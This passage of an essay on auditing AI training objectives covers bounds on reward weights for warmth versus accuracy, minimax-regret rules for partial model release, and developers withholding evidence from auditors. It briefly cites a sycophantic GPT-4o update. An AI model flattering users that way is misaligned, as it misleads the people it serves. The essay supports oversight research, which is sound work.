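The breakdown point should also allow for the KL penalty, which the table ignores. If the rejected candidate's penalty was larger than the later model's, the pass holds only while the difference plus the slack stays below 0.025. With a difference of 0.015, for example, the slack would have to stay below 0.01.

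The report should name the evidence behind each assumption. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's statements about training. At the next level, auditors also see samples of training logs and some of the training data. Audits at both levels might produce the range from 0.20 to 0.43, but auditors at the second could check whether the developer's account of the run matched the logs.

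Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop holding. If the developer trains the model again, a correct finding about what an earlier training run rewarded remains true of that run but no longer describes the product. The audit report should therefore identify the exact model versions compared and the release they correspond to.

### Choosing the next piece of evidence

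The evidence that narrows a range most is not always the most useful. Narrowing the range for warmth's weight from 0.20–1 to 0.45–0.55 would remove seven-eighths of it but leave the claim undecided. Narrowing it to 0.20–0.49 would settle the claim, even though that range is almost three times as wide as 0.45–0.55.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. So once the bounds are sharp, further analysis of the same log-ratios can't narrow them without new assumptions.

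| New evidence | What it can add | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint or rejected candidate | Another inequality on the weights | The auditor must know why the developer didn't release it |
| A controlled training run | An estimate of the slack, or the effect of one change | It is expensive, and may not match the original run |
| A new set of prompts | Contrasts that separate features or cover untested uses | It can't show how far training fell short |
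| Reward scores | Weights that don't depend on training having succeeded | The developer must supply them |

An auditor can often predict whether a checkpoint will help. If a checkpoint has a more warmth and b less accuracy than the later model, and the developer rejected it for its score, then warmth's weight is at most b/(a + b). This limit is below 0.5 only when the gain in warmth exceeds the loss in accuracy. A checkpoint with 0.05 more warmth and 0.15 less accuracy would allow any weight up to 0.75, so the auditor needn't spend time establishing why the developer rejected it.

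Reward scores can reveal a feature's weight, whether or not training reached its optimum. If two equally accurate responses differ in warmth by 0.5 and their scores differ by 0.15, warmth's weight is 0.15/0.5, or 0.30. This assumes that the scores are on the same scale as the weights. If the scale is unknown, adding a second pair that differs only in accuracy gives the ratio of the two weights. The scores can also show that the list of features is wrong, if a weighted sum of warmth and accuracy fails to predict the scores of other responses.

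A controlled run with a known reward helps the auditor choose the slack, though it doesn't add an inequality. If the shortfall in a similar run were 0.01, the claim would still pass. A shortfall of 0.04 would raise the upper limit to 0.54 and make the claim undecided.

New prompts help most when they separate features that had always appeared together or cover more of the model's uses. Testing 95 percent of use instead of 90 percent narrows the worst-case range for the overall change in a behaviour from 20 percentage points to 10.

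New prompts are usually the best place to start because the auditor can write them without the developer's help. If they can't settle the claim, reward scores should generally come next. A controlled run makes sense when the verdict depends on the slack or on separating the effects of several changes.

### Acting while a claim is undecided

A verdict alone should not decide a release, since it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Manski makes a similar criticism of medical researchers, who conventionally choose treatments using statistical tests that fix the probability of each kind of error without considering how much harm each error would do. He argues that decision makers can instead choose an action that performs reasonably well under every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

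Suppose releasing a model to everyone is worth between −6 and +2 across the objectives in the identified set, and holding it back is worth 0. The audit supplies the possible objectives, but someone else has to judge how good or bad a release would be under each.

Under a worst-case rule, which economists call maximin, you choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Full release could be worth −6 and holding the model back is worth 0, so under this rule you hold it back.

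Minimax regret instead means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an action does than the best action in hindsight. Full release risks a regret of 6, and holding back risks a regret of 2. If the developer can release the model to a share s of users, the regret is 6s if release is harmful and 2(1 − s) if it is beneficial. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when the developer releases the model to a quarter of users.

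| Share of users | Regret if full release is worth −6 | Regret if full release is worth +2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 6 | 0 | 6 |

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for the lowest achievable maximum regret, which is the product of the two regrets divided by their sum. Here that is 12/8, or 1.5. Without the option of a partial release, the lowest maximum regret is 2.

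*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that minimax regret assigns everyone the same action when that action is better throughout the range, and splits people between the actions when either could be better. The claim that release is better than holding back would pass or fail in the first case and be undecided in the second. Other claims may not matter to the decision. For example, if release is beneficial under every objective in the set, the developer can release the model even though the claim about warmth's weight is undecided.

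The worst-case rule doesn't depend on how much good a release might do. If the value of a release lay between −0.1 and +100, the rule would still rule it out, while minimax regret would recommend releasing the model to 99.9 percent of users. But minimax regret is sensitive to exaggerated benefits. A developer who persuaded a regulator that the best outcome was worth 18 instead of 2 would raise the recommended share in the example from 25 to 75 percent.

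The formula also assumes that releasing the model to a quarter of users brings a quarter of the harm or benefit. That may be reasonable for flattery if the users are a random sample and don't influence one another. The assumption fails if a single malicious user could cause the full harm. Any release would then risk a regret of 6, so holding the model back would be best under both rules. Publishing a model's weights creates a similar problem, because the developer can't stop copies from spreading.

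If harm grows faster than the number of users, a larger share may be justified. Suppose harm is proportional to the square of the share and benefit is still proportional to the share. The minimax-regret choice is then to release the model to about 43 percent of users, with a maximum regret of about 1.1.

A partial release can also produce evidence, but only if the developer measures the right behaviour. OpenAI did not do this when it trialled its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

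The same calculation helps decide whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose a further test would narrow the value of release to either −6 to −1 or −2 to +2. Holding back would carry no regret after the first result, and releasing to half of users would limit regret to 1 after the second. Even the less helpful result lowers the maximum regret from 1.5 to 1, so the test is worth running if the test itself and the delay reduce value by less than 0.5 in total.

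Statisticians don't agree on a single form of the regret rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, with sample data, many different rules can achieve the lowest maximum regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that minimising average squared regret always leads to a fractional choice, however narrow the identified set. An audit report should therefore give the range of values as well as any recommended share, so that readers can apply a different rule.

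### Wide ranges and single numbers

A wide range can still settle a claim, as the one from 0.20 to 0.43 does, although critics of partial identification often object that its ranges are too wide to use. When a range doesn't settle the claim, the auditor can report which assumptions would. Masten and Poirier point out that the breakdown frontier is always point-identified, even when the quantity of interest is not.

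This is little help if a claim is undecided under every assumption the auditor finds credible. The audit then can't support the claim, and decisions about the model have to rest on other evidence, such as direct tests of its behaviour.

Regulators may still want one number. Manski describes the same pressure in climate science, where researchers combine the results of many models into a single projection, partly because they think policymakers need one. He and two colleagues instead treated each credible climate model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to choose a policy. A rule like this can give a regulator the one decision it needs from a range. If the law requires a numerical threshold, the threshold could apply to the breakdown point. For example, if claims had to hold up to a slack of 0.02, the claim about warmth would pass.

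Reporting a single estimate can also lead to worse decisions. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) simulated a central bank that treated its estimates as exact. In one policy setting, its median expected regret was almost eight times that of a bank that allowed for uncertainty, and in another it was three times as high. These simulations concerned estimation error, so they are only indirect evidence about the harm of ignoring an identified set.

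### When the developer withholds evidence

A developer could deliberately keep the range of possible weights wide. Suppose it claims that its training objective gave warmth a weight below 0.5, when the weight was actually 0.8. The developer would prefer an undecided audit to a failed one, so it might withhold the reward scores.

The remedy is to decide in advance whom an undecided verdict counts against. If developers may release a model unless a claim fails, they can gain by withholding evidence. Requiring the claim to pass first puts the burden of proof on them, so withholding evidence can prevent the release. But in the release example, this rule means holding the model back, which raises the maximum regret from 1.5 to 2. The rule could also block harmless models when the evidence needed to pass doesn't exist.

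Under *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, a financial auditor must first ask management to lift any restriction it has placed on the auditor's access. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to those who oversee the company and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the possible errors could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor withdraws or declines to give an opinion. The PCAOB's standard also allows auditors to decline to give an opinion when evidence is unavailable because of the client's record-retention policy. A similar rule for AI audits would stop developers from benefiting by deleting checkpoints.

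Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite both accounting standards, but those standards allow adverse opinions only when the auditor has enough evidence of serious errors. The milder approach suits audits of training objectives better because a refusal doesn't show what training rewarded. The verdict should stay undecided, which can still prevent the release if the company bears the burden of proof.

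That burden must also cover evidence about the alternatives. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2025) gives an example in which the average outcome is 0.25 without a treatment and 0.125 with it. A researcher who wants policymakers to choose the treatment withholds only the outcomes of one group of untreated people. The average with treatment is still known to be 0.125, but the average without it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Policymakers who follow a worst-case rule compare 0.125 with 0 and choose the treatment, even though it is the inferior option.

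Rosenthal proves that, in a broad class of treatment problems, a researcher can get a decision maker who plans for the worst case to make any choice the researcher wants by hiding at most one dimension of the data. A developer might similarly disclose everything about a new model but hide an unfavourable comparison with the old one. Regulators should therefore require evidence about both versions before allowing the new one to replace the old.

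Minimax regret offers some protection against selective disclosure. In Rosenthal's example, it would give the inferior treatment to only a quarter of people. Rosenthal shows that when decision makers can divide people between treatments, researchers can no longer bring about every possible choice through selective disclosure, although they can still change the share of people who get each treatment.
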